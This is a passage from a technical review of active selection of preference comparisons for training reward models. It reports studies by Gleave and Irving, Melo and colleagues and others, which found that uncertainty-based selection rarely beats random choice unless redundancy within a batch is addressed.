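Zhang and colleagues checked whether their comparisons covered more directions, which is closer to measuring uncertainty than a win rate is. They report that their bonus raised the effective number of dimensions from 73% of the total to 81%, and that the share of variation in the ten strongest directions fell from 69% to 59%. These figures are incompatible under the formulas they give. If ten directions contain 59% of the variation, the effective number of dimensions is at most $10/0.59^2\approx29$, or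 about 6% of the 512 total.

### Comparisons with random selection

Choosing comparisons with a plausible uncertainty estimate does not necessarily reduce the number of labels needed, as Gleave and Irving found in an early study. They used comparisons of Reddit summaries and an ensemble of reward models with 417 million parameters. They gave each member the same pretrained network and a new random last layer, then fine-tuned all its weights. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and picked one to label, up to a total of 4,096 labels. They tried picking by uncertainty sampling, Thompson sampling and the largest variance between members. None of these methods was significantly more accurate than random selection over five seeds.

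To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on all the human labels and used it to generate artificial labels whose true probabilities they knew. The rank correlation between the ensemble's variance and its actual error was 0.25 with three members and at most 0.36 with 42, although the total predicted probabilities were well calibrated. They suspect that the members were too similar because they shared a pretrained network, which fits the later finding of Eisenstein and colleagues about pretraining seeds. They also note that label noise varied a lot between pairs and was often large enough to mask epistemic uncertainty, which would defeat uncertainty sampling in particular.

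The test may have understated how much choosing comparisons carefully can help. The pool contained only existing pairs of summaries, and if most of these were about equally informative, no selection rule could do much better than picking pairs at random.

Two years later, Melo and colleagues got the same negative result on the same Reddit data, using information gain computed from an ensemble of adapters. They traced part of the problem to choosing pairs in batches. Information gain scores each pair as if it were the only one chosen, so a batch can contain many near-copies. In the earlier example, the first response is either three points better or three points worse, with even odds. One label for that pair provides 0.72 bits, so ten copies would have a combined score of 7.2 bits. But there is only one bit to learn, so the other nine labels can add at most 0.28 bits in total. In Melo and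 colleagues' experiments, only about 70% of the prompts in a batch were distinct.

Melo and colleagues added a second term to the information-gain criterion to favor prompts that are far from those already selected in the language model's feature space. With both terms, they needed 33% fewer labels than random selection to learn the Reddit preferences equally well, and 68% fewer when they tested the same reward models on news summaries. The 33% reduction barely changed with base models of 70 and 140 billion parameters, while information gain alone still brought no benefit on the Reddit data. So the improvement came from avoiding redundant labels, not from a larger model or a better posterior. They measured success by the likelihood of held-out labels and did not train policies.

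Active selection may help even less when a strong policy generates fresh responses. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) found little or no benefit from it in an online version of DPO, with judges ranging from small reward models to GPT-5. The paper attributes this to modern base models already containing much of the relevant knowledge, and to the current policy supplying a rich set of candidates whichever ones are labelled. The study tried only one strategy, which selects prompts by entropy and then filters pairs by reward margin. Reward margins do not separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, so the result is stronger evidence against that strategy than against selecting by information gain. It also leaves open whether the result holds for models with 70 billion parameters or more.

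Zhou and Biyik's robot experiments suggest another reason why results differ. Selection helped their ensemble much more than it helped PreferenceEKF, which already learned quickly from random comparisons. Selection helps more when random comparisons are poor, and a developer who replaces stale responses with fresh ones has already made the random comparisons better.
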